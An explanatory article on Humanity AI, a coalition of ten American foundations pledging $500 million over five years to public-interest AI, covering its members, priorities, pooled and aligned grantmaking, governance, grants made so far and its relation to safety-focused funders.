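# Humanity AI: the $500 million foundation coalition for public-interest AI

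## What is Humanity AI, and who is behind it?

Humanity AI is a coalition of American foundations that funds work on how artificial intelligence affects the public and on who gets a say in it. Ten foundations announced it on 14 October 2025, with a pledge of $500 million over five years. Humanity AI (2026) describes the efforts it supports as US-based. Its goal is often called public-interest AI, meaning AI that people build, govern and use to benefit the public, with the public taking part in the decisions.

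Humanity AI makes grants through both a pooled fund and aligned grantmaking. A pooled fund is one that several foundations pay into and that the coalition uses to make grants in its own name. In aligned grantmaking, a member makes grants from its own budget, through its own process, and counts them towards the coalition's goals. Humanity AI's fiscal sponsor is Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages giving on behalf of other donors. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that houses a project with no legal identity of its own, holding its money and employing its staff. Humanity AI differs from safety-focused funders, whose AI grants aim mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as loss of control or mass-casualty misuse.

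The MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network co-chair the coalition. It had no executive director for its first nine months. In July 2026, Omidyar Network introduced Beth Goldberg as the first (*Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society*, 2026). She came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes free, open-source tools, where she had run research and development for eight years.

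### Priorities and aims

The founders agreed on five priorities. The wording varies a little between the launch announcements of the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025), but the substance is much the same:

- **Democracy:** protect rights, free expression and access to trustworthy information, and make the use of AI transparent and accountable.
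- **Education:** steer AI in education towards the interests of all students.
- **Humanities and culture:** protect the work of artists and other creators from theft, and strengthen their ownership of it.
- **Labor and economy:** see that AI enhances how people work and does not replace them.
- **Security:** hold the builders and deployers of AI to high standards, in products from driverless cars to automated lending decisions.

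Each member committed to making grants in one or more of these areas, so a foundation could meet the commitment by spending its whole contribution on the arts. The launch announcements set no minimum for any single area.

The coalition's homepage, preserved in a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI*, also lists three aims. The coalition wants to widen the group of people who make key decisions about AI, from design through to governance. It also wants to strengthen organisations that bring people together and make their voices heard, and to support public goods that give people access to AI and control over it. Siegel Family Endowment, one of the smaller members, labels these aims talent, public voice and public good, and gives datasets and computing power as examples of public goods.

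The priorities are areas of life and the aims are ways of acting in them, so most projects have one of each. For example, the founders named the Berkeley Labor Center as a planned grantee in Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. The center trains union organisers so that workers can help decide how their employers use AI, which makes labor its priority and public voice its aim.

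### The ten members

The foundations did not say at the launch which of them would fund which priority, so the matches in the table are inferences from what each one usually funds.

| Member | Where its money comes from | What it usually funds | Priorities that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation (co-chair) | John D. MacArthur's insurance and property fortune | Climate, criminal justice, local news, fellowships for creative individuals | Labor and economy; democracy |
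| Omidyar Network (co-chair) | The fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar | Work on who holds power over digital technology and who benefits from it | Democracy; labor and economy |
| Doris Duke Foundation | The Duke family's tobacco and electricity fortune | Performing arts, among other fields | Humanities and culture |
| Ford Foundation | The Ford family's car fortune | Work against inequality | Labor and economy; democracy |
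| Kapor Foundation | The fortune of Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus | Racial equity in technology | Labor and economy; education |
| Lumina Foundation | The sale of a student-loan business in 2000 | Education after high school | Education |
| Mellon Foundation | Andrew W. Mellon's banking and industrial fortune | Arts and humanities | Humanities and culture |
| Mozilla Foundation | The Firefox browser, mostly through payments from Google for search traffic | An open internet | Democracy |
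| David and Lucile Packard Foundation | The fortune of Hewlett-Packard's co-founder David Packard | Conservation, science, the health of women and children | No obvious match |
| Siegel Family Endowment | The fortune of David Siegel, co-founder of the hedge fund Two Sigma | Learning, the workforce and infrastructure | Education; labor and economy |

The culture priority makes more sense given who funds the coalition. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) describes the foundation as the country's largest supporter of the arts and humanities. The Doris Duke Foundation has given more than $40 million in prizes to dance, jazz and theatre artists since 2012. Its *What does abundant creativity require?* argues that artists should receive the same protections and support as other workers. On that view, training a generative model on a performer's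 work is as much a labor issue as a cultural one, which helps explain why arts funders and inequality funders joined the same coalition.

The Lumina Foundation (2025) has an equally direct interest. By 2040, it wants 75 percent of the labor force to hold a degree or another credential that leads to prosperity. If AI takes the entry-level jobs those credentials lead to, meeting the target will matter much less. MacArthur has also directed new money of its own toward work, and at the launch it was hiring a director for AI Opportunity, a programme on the economy and the workforce.

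The Associated Press, in *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence*, matched five of the ten members to a cause but described Packard only by its size. Siegel committed $1 million to join, whereas an equal split of the $500 million would be $50 million per member. Joshua Elder, Siegel's head of grantmaking, said the coalition lets members learn from one another while keeping their individual strategies.

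Five of the ten funders get their money from technology. Omidyar, Kapor, Packard and Mozilla clearly do, and Siegel does through a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. The founders talk about helping people outside Silicon Valley, but a good part of the funding comes from people who did well there. That doesn't undermine the case for the coalition.

The founders expected other funders to join and invited them to do so at the launch. In July 2026 Omidyar Network wrote of "a growing number" of funding partners but named only the original ten. Humanity AI listed the same ten as "founding partners" in September 2026 and has not named any others.

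### The founders' argument

John Palfrey, president of MacArthur, and Michele Jawando, who heads Omidyar Network, made most of the public case for the coalition. Palfrey said in the launch announcement that "the stakes are too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies." Jawando told the Associated Press that those companies were not investing heavily in uses with a clear human benefit. The story's examples of such uses included help for students with disabilities and translation for refugees. Jawando pointed to OpenAI's announcement the week before that ChatGPT could sell goods for Etsy merchants and order food from Uber Eats.

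A shopping feature is thin evidence of where the industry's research money goes, since it only shows what one company launched that week. The point about concentration doesn't depend on it, though, because even a company that chose its products well would still be choosing them for everyone else.

Jawando argued that government could act as a counterweight, but that the Trump administration was rolling back regulation to speed up AI. That leaves civil society, which includes the research institutes, unions, advocacy groups and community organisations that speak for people who neither own the companies nor write the rules. She argued that these groups needed more money and coordination to be heard.

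Jawando explained to Fast Company how the coalition's money is meant to influence companies. The coalition funds scientists, academics, advocates and young people to raise the issues, their work strengthens policymakers' position, and policymakers then give companies a reason to change their behavior. She thinks companies would benefit too, because people who feel shut out of an industrial revolution tend to turn against it.

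The plan depends on government, yet it exists partly because government has retreated from regulation. State legislatures, courts, union contracts or a later administration could fill that gap, but in the launch interviews neither Palfrey nor Jawando said which of them the coalition was counting on.

The claim that people want more of a say has better support. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 55 percent wanted more control over its use in their own lives. But wanting more control does not mean wanting ten foundations to choose the organisations that will ask for it.

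### Is $500 million enough to matter?

The pledge is tiny compared with what the industry spends. According to Fast Company, it equals a quarter of the seed round of one start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati. Palfrey acknowledged the gap, saying that MacArthur could put its entire $9 billion in assets into AI and still not come close to what technology companies and their investors are putting in.

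The founders say they are not trying to match it. Palfrey said that ten foundations with different angles could achieve more by working together and sharing what they learn than they could apart. Jawando spoke of pulling up "a few more chairs at the table", since one or two people now say how AI should be used. She told the Associated Press that companies mostly offer efficiency, while the coalition wants to ask what people need to flourish.

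Whether this works depends on what the money buys. Policy research, legal advocacy and training for union organisers cost much less than building AI models, so $100 million a year is a substantial sum for them. It is also large by the standards of philanthropy. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders announced in July 2025 that they would spend $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. For policy and advocacy work, AI companies' spending on lobbying would be a better comparison, but the founders did not give that figure.

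The answer is much weaker for the third aim, public goods, because anyone who wants to provide computing power to the public has to buy it in the same market as the AI companies. The gap Palfrey described matters a great deal in that market.

### The 2023 pledge

Six of Humanity AI's ten members (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard) had joined a similar effort two years earlier. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest and would form a network to coordinate new giving, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). The other four funders in 2023 were Democracy Fund, the Heising-Simons Foundation, Open Society Foundations and Wallace Global Fund. Neither MacArthur nor Omidyar Network mentioned the earlier pledge when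 announcing Humanity AI, so the idea that Humanity AI grew out of it is an inference from their shared members and themes.

The membership changed largely in line with the agenda. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) lists five areas: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, the transparency and accountability of AI companies, and international rules. Democracy and work remained priorities in 2025. Education and culture became priorities of their own, and Lumina, Mellon and Doris Duke joined. International rules were no longer a priority, and Open Society Foundations, which funds work across the world, was no longer a member. The relationship with government changed too. In 2023 Jawando, then a senior vice president at Omidyar Network, praised Harris's leadership as "deeply needed". Two years later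 she cited federal policy as a reason for foundations to act.

It was never clear how much of the $200 million was new. Omidyar Network wrote that the ten funders were "contributing" the money, and the Kapor Foundation wrote that they were "deploying" it. But Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says the ten "collectively have $200 million invested in this field", which reads more like a count of existing grants. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported at the time that the funders had already begun handing out money.

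Omidyar Network was the first of the group to launch its own AI fund, of $30 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet that cited Axios. In May 2024, Kapor and Omidyar Network joined the San Francisco Foundation in a $25 million commitment to equity in AI. However, Kapor Foundation's *National Funders Commit $25M* (2024) presents that commitment as a response to an order by California's governor, and it may have been unrelated to the Harris pledge. The ten funders had promised to meet in 2024 to review their progress, but none seems to have published a total of what they spent.

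## Where is the $500 million, and who decides how it is spent?

The $500 million is a joint pledge, the total that ten foundations expect to spend over five years, and is not held in a single account. Only part of it passes through the pooled fund. Most will probably go directly from each foundation's own budget to grantees.

The ten foundations behind the $500 million pledge still control their own grantmaking. MacArthur Foundation wrote at the launch that the new investments would come "across their respective grantmaking portfolios". Many accounts confuse the pledge with the fund. *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*, published by Granted AI, a company that sells software to grant seekers, says that in earlier coalitions "each foundation kept its own checkbook", whereas Humanity AI is "a true pooled fund". The mistake is easy to make because Humanity AI calls itself a "$500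 million five-year collaborative grantmaking initiative".

### Two routes for a dollar

Packard, for example, used the pooled route in 2025, when it made a grant to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (RPA) for Humanity AI. RPA holds that grant for the project, along with any money other members pay in. The coalition chooses a grantee, and RPA makes the payment. RPA formally has the final say because it legally owns the money, but a sponsor like RPA normally follows a project's choice as long as the grant serves a charitable purpose.

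RPA has no part in aligned grantmaking. In *10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*, the MacArthur Foundation named eight organisations it had chosen and would fund directly, and presented the grants as support for Humanity AI. Aligned grantmaking needs no new staff or shared budget, which is probably why the members started with it. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), they planned to coordinate their grants in the fall of 2025 and pool money in 2026.

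MacArthur does not accept unsolicited applications in its AI programmes, according to *Chicago Commitment*, a profile of the foundation by Kindora, a company that compiles tax filings and programme details. An organisation unknown to MacArthur's staff therefore has little chance of receiving the foundation's aligned money. The pooled fund is more accessible, at least through its open call. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* directs applicants to an online system run by Lever for Change, a nonprofit that organises grant competitions and also receives money from MacArthur.

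### Why use a fiscal sponsor?

To start a new charity, the ten foundations would have had to incorporate it, appoint a board, apply for tax-exempt status and set up payroll and accounts, which is a lot of work for a five-year project. RPA already has all of this, along with health insurance and retirement benefits for the staff, and Humanity AI still keeps its own name and strategy.

RPA also does this on a large scale. According to Hewlett Foundation's grant record *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors*, RPA was founded in 2002 and has helped make more than $4 billion in grants. Several members of the coalition knew it well. Packard Foundation's *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors* lists 30 grants to RPA worth $41.7 million, most of them for projects that RPA houses. MacArthur, Omidyar Network and Packard had all funded one of these projects, the Trust for Civic Infrastructure, in which funders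 jointly support local civic life. MacArthur has also supported the Fund for Shared Insight, another donor collaborative at RPA, which works on communication between funders and the people they hope to help.

Outsiders cannot look up how much money the pool has received or how much remains unless Humanity AI or RPA publishes separate accounts. An independent American charity files its own public annual tax return, but a project inside a sponsor usually does not, because its income and spending are included in the sponsor's return.

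### Who decides

The clearest public description of the governance is Humanity AI's job advertisement *Executive Director*, which had a deadline of 22 February 2026. A Steering Committee of funders governs the overall strategy, and "a broader table of funder participants" helps shape the strategies for both pooled and aligned money. The executive director reports to the committee's co-chairs, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, and has overall responsibility for strategy and operations. The advertised salary was $200,000 to $300,000.

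So the director is on RPA's staff but answers to two of the funders. Part of the job is to coordinate the members and steer their different priorities towards a common mission. That could be difficult, since a foundation that cares about jazz musicians and one that cares about college credentials may want to spend the pooled money on quite different things.

Funders hold every role in this structure except the director's. The ad mentions no seats for workers, artists or teachers. That is normal for a pooled fund but awkward for a coalition that wants more people to take part in decisions about AI. The coalition could still consult such people or ask them to help judge applications. Neither the ad nor the launch announcement covers how many seats the committee has, whether larger contributors get more voting power, or who gives final approval to a grant.

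Omidyar Network announced Beth Goldberg's appointment on 29 July 2026. At Google's Jigsaw, she had worked with residents and elected officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, on an online town hall that used AI. Omidyar Network calls it America's largest digital town hall. That project is the closest match to her new job because it tried to bring a whole community into local decisions. Earlier in her career, she worked on human rights and internet infrastructure with Article 19, a free-expression group, and on access to information in authoritarian countries with Freedom House. She also teaches a graduate course on AI and democracy at Yale.

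According to Omidyar Network, Goldberg will oversee the whole "$500 million grantmaking commitment". Her direct control must be much narrower, because under the aligned route Mellon and Ford each decide for themselves what to fund, though she can try to persuade them. She also arrived after the funders had made the first big decisions about the pool. In May 2026, the Ford Foundation reported more than $18 million in pooled grants, of which the coalition had awarded $8 million and reserved $10 million for the open call.

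### How big is the pooled fund?

Humanity AI has not published a target for the pool, so any figure is an estimate. The best starting point is the grant listed in Packard's database, $2.3 million over 60 months, or $460,000 a year. Packard has given other RPA projects far more, including $5 million over two years, awarded the same year, to one that works on reproductive health and rights. Packard filed the Humanity AI grant under democracy, rights and governance, which suggests that this conservation and science funder joined the coalition mainly because of its interest in democracy.

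If all ten members paid in as much as Packard, the pool would come to $23 million, or 4.6 percent of the pledge, though their actual contributions may differ widely.

MacArthur's share is probably larger. Its 2025 tax filing, as copied by Kindora, includes $10 million to RPA "in support of the governance of artificial intelligence in the public interest". The filing does not name Humanity AI, but the recipient and year fit, and it would be odd for MacArthur to pay RPA that much for a separate AI project just as it was launching this one.

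There is little evidence for the other members. Siegel committed $1 million to join, which could be either its payment into the pool or its entire pledge. Kindora's *Omidyar Network Fund Inc* lists the larger 2025 grants from Omidyar Network, the co-chair, and the ones to RPA were all for two other projects, the Trust for Civic Infrastructure and the Pop Culture Collaborative. Omidyar Network may have given to Humanity AI later. A web search found no matching entry for Ford, and the remaining members' databases and later tax filings may contain more evidence.

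The $18 million in pooled grants is a rough minimum. The $23 million figure looks low because it would leave less than $5 million for staff and all further grants until 2030. The table shows how the estimate changes with more generous assumptions.

| Assumption about contributions | Size of pool | Share of pledge |
|---|---|---|
| All ten members give $2.3 million | $23 million | 4.6% |
| MacArthur gives $10 million, Siegel $1 million, the other eight $2.3 million each | $29.4 million | 5.9% |
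| As above, but Ford and Mellon give $25 million each | $74.8 million | 15% |

The $25 million in the last row is a guess, chosen because Ford and Mellon are among the richest foundations in the country. For the pool to hold half of the pledge, the average member would have to give $25 million, almost 11 times as much as Packard. That seems unlikely. A pool of $30 million to $75 million is more plausible, though one very large gift would make that estimate too low. If the pool is in that range, the members would spend at least 85 percent of the pledge through their own grantmaking.

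### Is the money new?

At the launch the foundations promised "new investments", and the MacArthur Foundation later wrote of "more than $500 million in new investments". "New" could mean any grant made after October 2025, even one that renews an old grant, or it could mean spending beyond what the foundations already gave to AI work.

A foundation that already spends $10 million a year on AI could pledge $50 million over five years and keep its promise in the first sense without increasing its spending. The pledge would bring more money into the field only in the second sense.

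An outsider could tell which meaning applies if the foundations published a breakdown of the pledge by member, what each member previously spent on AI, and a rule for what counts as aligned. They do not seem to have published any of these.

Members commit to making grants in at least one of the five priority areas, which is the nearest thing the coalition has to a rule. Those areas are broad enough to cover an arts prize, a study of automated lending or a school's policy on chatbots. The coalition focuses on the United States, but it seems to hold members to that only loosely. MacArthur's $10 million in aligned grants included $2 million for the London School of Economics to hold a global forum on AI and social science. This suggests that each member decides for itself which grants count as aligned.

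Some members already had AI programmes with similar aims. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes a programme for democratic oversight of AI through evaluation, auditing and accountability. A grant from that programme could easily qualify as aligned. Omidyar Network's 2025 tax filing, in Kindora's copy, lists at least seven grants, about $2 million in total, to organisations that study AI or for AI projects. The recipients include Data & Society, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Partnership on AI. The filing also lists $250,000 for the Berkeley Labor Center, which the founders had named as a planned grantee of the coalition. Only the year of each grant is given, so it is unclear which ones came before the launch. The list also doesn't show whether Omidyar Network counts any of them towards the pledge.

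The 2023 pledge is a reason for caution about the $500 million, because its $200 million seems to have included existing grants. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* (2023) describes the participants as "already investing" that amount. Six of those funders also belong to Humanity AI, and they may be counting differently this time.

That $200 million is also the closest thing to a baseline, but it is a poor one because MacArthur did not say what period it covered. If it covered two years of grants, the 2023 group was already spending $100 million a year, the same as Humanity AI's planned average. If it covered five years, the group was spending $40 million a year, and Humanity AI's planned average is two and a half times that. The two coalitions also have different members, so the comparison would be rough even if the period were known.

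Some of the money is very likely new in the stronger sense. MacArthur created its AI Opportunity programme around the time of the launch, and Mellon, Lumina and Doris Duke were not part of the 2023 group. Outsiders cannot work out how much is new. A foundation could also increase its AI spending by cutting another programme, which would be new money for AI but not for charity as a whole.

Double counting is another risk. The running total will be too high if Packard counts its $2.3 million towards the pledge when it pays RPA, and Humanity AI counts the same money again when RPA passes it to grantees. The members' tax filings will eventually list their payments, but a standard filing has no field for marking a grant as aligned with Humanity AI, so only the foundations can identify which grants are.

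## What has it funded so far?

By early December 2026, publicly recorded grants made in Humanity AI's name totalled about $18 million, from MacArthur's own budget and the pooled fund. Humanity AI had set aside another $10 million for an open call, to which any eligible organisation could apply.

### MacArthur's aligned grants

MacArthur gave the first money, $10 million in aligned grants to eight organisations. It called these its initial grants and did not mention the pooled round of May 2026, so it probably announced them in late 2025 or early 2026.

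| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry's power | $2 million | Expand its work on national security and AI |
| Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank | $2 million | Help decision-makers understand AI and write policy for it |
| London School of Economics | $2 million | A global forum on AI and social science |
| New America, a Washington think tank | $1 million | The Shangri La Series, an international dialogue on AI, and related work on geopolitics |
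| Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism | $1 million | Expand a network of journalists who report on AI's effects |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank on inequality | $1 million | Research on how to measure AI's effect on the economy and workforce |
| Data & Society, a research institute on technology's social effects | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public conversations about AI |
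| Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to human rights abuses | $500,000 | New AI infrastructure for civil society |

MacArthur Foundation described the grants as "representative", but they add up to exactly $10 million, so the list is probably complete.

Most of this money pays for research, reporting and discussion. The three Washington think tanks received $4 million between them. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group is the only recipient whose stated purpose is to build technology, and it received one of the two smallest grants. No union, school or arts organisation is on the list. This mix of grants fits Jawando's plan to influence companies through policymakers, but it does less for people who want a direct say at work or at school.

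MacArthur also seems to interpret the security priority broadly. AI Now's grant is for work on national security, quite a different subject from the driverless cars and automated lending that the founders mentioned at the launch. New America's dialogue, like the London forum, is international.

### Have other members announced aligned grants?

No other member seems to have published a list of grants that it counts towards Humanity AI, but some have made grants that would fit. The largest clear example is Mellon's grant of $5 million over five years to HathiTrust, a nonprofit library of 19 million digitised books. Dan Cohen, who runs the library at Northeastern University, announced it on 27 August 2026 in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* (Cohen, 2026). HathiTrust's two partners in the project are Northeastern and Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who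 want their work to benefit the public.

The partners will use AI to improve the catalogue and let readers search the collection interactively. They also plan to offer scholars a lawful source of book text for noncommercial research, including training specialised language models. Universities that want to train a model on books currently have few good sources other than companies. The project would be a public good in the coalition's sense. It also fits the humanities priority, although that priority includes a promise to protect authors from theft. The partners have promised to consult authors and publishers, and how well they do this will matter a lot for in-copyright books.

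Neither Cohen nor HathiTrust presented the grant as part of Humanity AI. It grew out of a planning project that Mellon began funding in 2024, before the coalition existed. If Mellon counts the $5 million toward the pledge, it would be meeting part of the pledge by continuing work it had already started.

### The pooled round of May 2026

Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants on 12 May 2026. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and another $3 million went to AI Civics, a public education programme run by two other organisations. These grants come to $8 million, and the $10 million reserved for the open call brings the total to $18 million.

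| Recipient of $500,000 | Purpose |
|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labor, climate and government |
| Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group | Advocacy for civil rights and liberties with legislators and regulators |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | Accountability and repair for harms from AI and other digital technology |
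| Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank | Analysis and public discussion of AI issues, through its LEAD AI programme |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Connect researchers who work with communities |
| Kinfolk Tech | Art and technology about how people remember |
| Partnership on AI | Joint research by academics, civil society, industry and media |
| Pulitzer Center | Support for journalists worldwide who report on AI |
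| Student Defense, a legal group for students | Practical guidance on AI for colleges, especially those with few resources |
| TechEquity | Hold the technology industry accountable for its economic effects |

The foundations published different lists of recipients. The Ford Foundation and Siegel named all ten. The Mellon Foundation named nine, leaving out the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. Omidyar Network named seven, leaving out the same center as well as the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Mellon and Omidyar Network both introduced their lists with "include", so neither presented its list as complete.

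Most of the grants' stated purposes are as broad as mission statements. Student Defense's money is for a named project, but the Pulitzer Center's purpose, "to connect and equip journalists around the world," describes much of what it would be doing on AI anyway. The coalition may have given most recipients flexible support, which nonprofits generally prefer because they can spend it on rent and salaries. However, outsiders will find it hard to tell what the $500,000 changed.

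Partnership on AI (2026) says it is looking at how workers can steer AI towards higher incomes and less inequality, how developers can build systems that help people tell what is real, and how to assess AI agents early enough to take precautions. It did not say how it would divide the money among these three areas. Partnership on AI is the recipient closest to the industry, since large technology companies founded it in 2016 and companies still take part in its work.

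Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* describes the round as "Building Power, Not Just Commentary" and says the grants are not for thought pieces. That is a fair description of the grants to TechEquity and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which lobby for rules. It's a stretch for the Council on Foreign Relations, whose grant is to produce ideas and analysis and to promote discussion. Commentary is a legitimate thing to fund, and a good deal of this money pays for it.

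### What is AI Civics?

AI Civics is the largest project the pool has funded. Data & Society leads it, and its first partner is the Digital Public Library of America, a nonprofit that works with libraries across the country to widen access to knowledge. Data & Society (2026) put its share at $2 million. Japan's National Diet Library reported in *米国デジタル公共図書館(DPLA)、Humanity AIから110万ドルの助成金を受領* that the library organisation received $1.1 million. The combined $3.1 million is slightly more than the $3 million the coalition announced, which probably explains why the coalition described the whole round as "more than $18 million".

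The idea came from Understanding AI, a series of public events that Data & Society held with the New York Public Library in fall 2025. Audience members talked about AI's hidden downsides and asked for practical ways to influence how it is governed. Meg Young, who leads the programme, said many people feel that schools and workplaces are adopting AI without consulting the students, families and workers affected.

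The two-year programme starts in libraries and will then look for partners among labor organisations, faith groups and educational communities. It aims to lay the groundwork for a national coalition of civic groups whose members know how to influence local decisions about AI. Data & Society's *AI Civics* also describes a larger ambition of democratic power over the institutions that create and promote the technology.

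Local decisions are a sensible place to start. A school board that wants to buy a tutoring chatbot holds public meetings, and a parent who knows what to ask about student data can affect the contract. But that parent has almost no influence over what an AI company trains next year, so AI Civics could work well locally without making much progress toward its larger goal.

The Digital Public Library of America also plans to help libraries work out how to adopt AI and to help the public learn to use and evaluate it, according to the National Diet Library. Part of the programme is therefore AI literacy, and Humanity AI later excluded projects with that as their main purpose from its open call.

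### The open call

In May 2026, the coalition promised an open call for organisations "at the frontiers of AI and the public interest", with details to follow. By July, when Omidyar Network introduced Beth Goldberg, the call covered only education, labor and the economy, and humanities and culture. Humanity AI opened the call, titled Communities Leading on AI, on 10 September and accepted applications until 21 October.

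Projects had to be community-led, which Humanity AI defined to mean that the people most affected by a technology set the goals, shape the approach and drive the work. A university that surveys teachers and then writes its own guidelines would not qualify, but a group of teachers that hires the university to help might.

Applicants could take one of three approaches:

- **Shape the rules.** Teachers might hold an assembly to write AI guidelines for schools, for example, or workers might organise for enforceable standards on AI in the workplace.
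- **Build AI on community terms.** The call gave priority to infrastructure such as datasets, audits and evaluations that cover overlooked communities. It would consider a product only if it was novel, filled a gap and involved its users in the design.
- **Challenge AI that does not serve the community.** A group of workers could fight AI surveillance by their employer, or artists could use their work to argue against the prevailing story about AI.

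Projects did not have to use AI. If an AI model was central to the work, the call gave priority to open-source and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, subject to the licence. This fits the aim of community control, since a group that runs its own copy of a model doesn't depend on a company to keep it available at the same price. The group still has to pay for computers and for someone to maintain the system, which is hard to do on a small grant.

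Humanity AI also excluded projects focused mainly on teaching people to use AI, spreading particular AI tools, or doing research without community leadership and action. Several earlier recipients, such as a forum on AI and social science, would have had difficulty qualifying under the last exclusion.

Lead organisations had to be US-based and have 501(c)(3) status, the tax status of most American charities. Individuals could apply through such an organisation. Most unions have a different status, 501(c)(5), so on a plain reading a union would need a charity to lead its application. This is odd because the call stated a particular interest in work led by workers.

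Grants could last up to three years. The coalition did not divide the $10 million among its three funding tiers in advance, so the number of awards could vary widely. The table shows, for each tier, how many awards there would be if all the money went to that tier.

| Size of grant | Type of project Humanity AI had in mind | Number of awards |
|---|---|---|
| $75,000 to $150,000 | A small pilot, or one person's project | 66 to 133 |
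| $150,000 to $500,000 | A defined project with a dedicated team | 20 to 66 |
| $500,000 to $1 million | A coalition, or a major technical project | 10 to 20 |

The coalition could therefore make between 10 and 133 awards. If it spent a third of the money in each tier and the average grant was in the middle of its tier, it would make about 44. Humanity AI does not seem to have announced any winners or the number of applicants yet.

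Humanity AI said it was looking for people who had not seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI, which makes the choice between a few large awards and many small ones matter more than usual. Those people are more likely to apply for $100,000 than for $1 million, but $100,000 over three years is about $33,000 a year, less than one organiser's full-time salary.

### Which priorities receive the most?

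The funders did not assign a priority to each grant, so the table below is an estimate based on the grants' stated purposes. It includes AI Civics at $3.1 million and excludes the open call.

| Priority | MacArthur | Pooled fund | Total | Grants counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | $2 million | $5.1 million | $7.1 million | AI Civics, AI Now (pooled), Center for Democracy and Technology, Data & Society, Distributed AI Research Institute, Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Pulitzer Center (both grants) |
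| Security | $2 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | AI Now (MacArthur), Center on Resilience & Digital Justice |
| Labor and economy | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | Equitable Growth, TechEquity |
| Education | $0 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Student Defense |
| Humanities and culture | $0 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Kinfolk Tech |
| No single priority | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million | Brookings, Council on Foreign Relations, London School of Economics, New America, Partnership on AI |

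Some of these choices are debatable. AI Now's pooled grant covers labor as well as government, and Brookings could count as democracy. Moving them would still leave democracy with far more money than education or culture. But adding Mellon's $5 million for HathiTrust would lift humanities and culture from last to second among the five priorities.

The open call leaves out democracy and security, so it will correct much of the imbalance. Only $1.5 million of the $8.1 million in pooled grants so far went to education, labor and culture. Once Humanity AI awards the next $10 million, those areas will have received $11.5 million of $18.1 million, or 64 percent of the pool's announced grants. But a tenants' group worried about automated screening, or a civil rights group worried about police use of facial recognition, had no obvious way to apply, even though both would have fitted the coalition's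 original priorities well.

The grants are also concentrated among a few recipients. Three organisations received money both from MacArthur and from the pool:

| Recipient | From MacArthur | From the pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Data & Society | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Pulitzer Center | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |

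Their combined $6.5 million is 36 percent of the total for the two sets of grants. Counting Omidyar Network's 2025 grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute and Partnership on AI, at least five of the pool's 12 recipients have received money directly from a co-chair. Funders often return to groups they know, and doing so saves time when a coalition has no staff. But this coalition wants to widen the group of people with influence over AI, and it began mostly with organisations that already had some. The open call is its first real attempt to reach others.

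### How much of the $500 million has been itemised?

MacArthur's $10 million and the pool's $8.1 million add up to $18.1 million, or 3.6 percent of the pledge. The $10 million open call, which still has no named recipients, brings the total to $28.1 million, or 5.6 percent. To avoid double counting, both totals exclude the members' payments into the pool.

By early December 2026, nearly 14 months into the five years, the coalition would have committed about $114 million at an even pace. The public can trace $18.1 million to named recipients, about 16% of that amount. The members have probably spent a lot more than $18.1 million, since only MacArthur has published a list of aligned grants. Foundations also tend to start slowly on a new programme, which may explain part of the gap.

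There are even fewer results to report, which is unsurprising because the pooled grants are less than seven months old. Recipients have mostly described plans. The most visible activity is from AI Civics. ISOC Live's *How AI Civics Can Build Public Power Over Tech* (2026) advertised a one-hour public event, in person and online, that Data & Society and the New York Public Library had scheduled for 6 November. No recipient seems to have reported a change in policy, contract or product that it credits to Humanity AI's money.

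## How does it relate to funders focused on AI safety?

Humanity AI and the safety-focused funders both want AI to be safe, but they mostly have different harms in mind. Humanity AI's own members describe its security priority differently. At the launch, the MacArthur Foundation gave driverless cars and automated lending as examples. On the same day, Omidyar Network wrote of "AI security risks across critical sectors like climate and energy". The Mellon Foundation used MacArthur's wording, and the Associated Press summarized the priority as "defending personal security".

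These descriptions would lead to different grants. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist is a product-safety problem, and a lending model that turns down qualified Black applicants is a civil rights problem. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid is a conventional security problem, and the only one of the three that a safety-focused funder would also see as its own. Neither co-chair's announcement mentions engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control. MacArthur mentioned national security, but as something people worry about, not as part of the priority.

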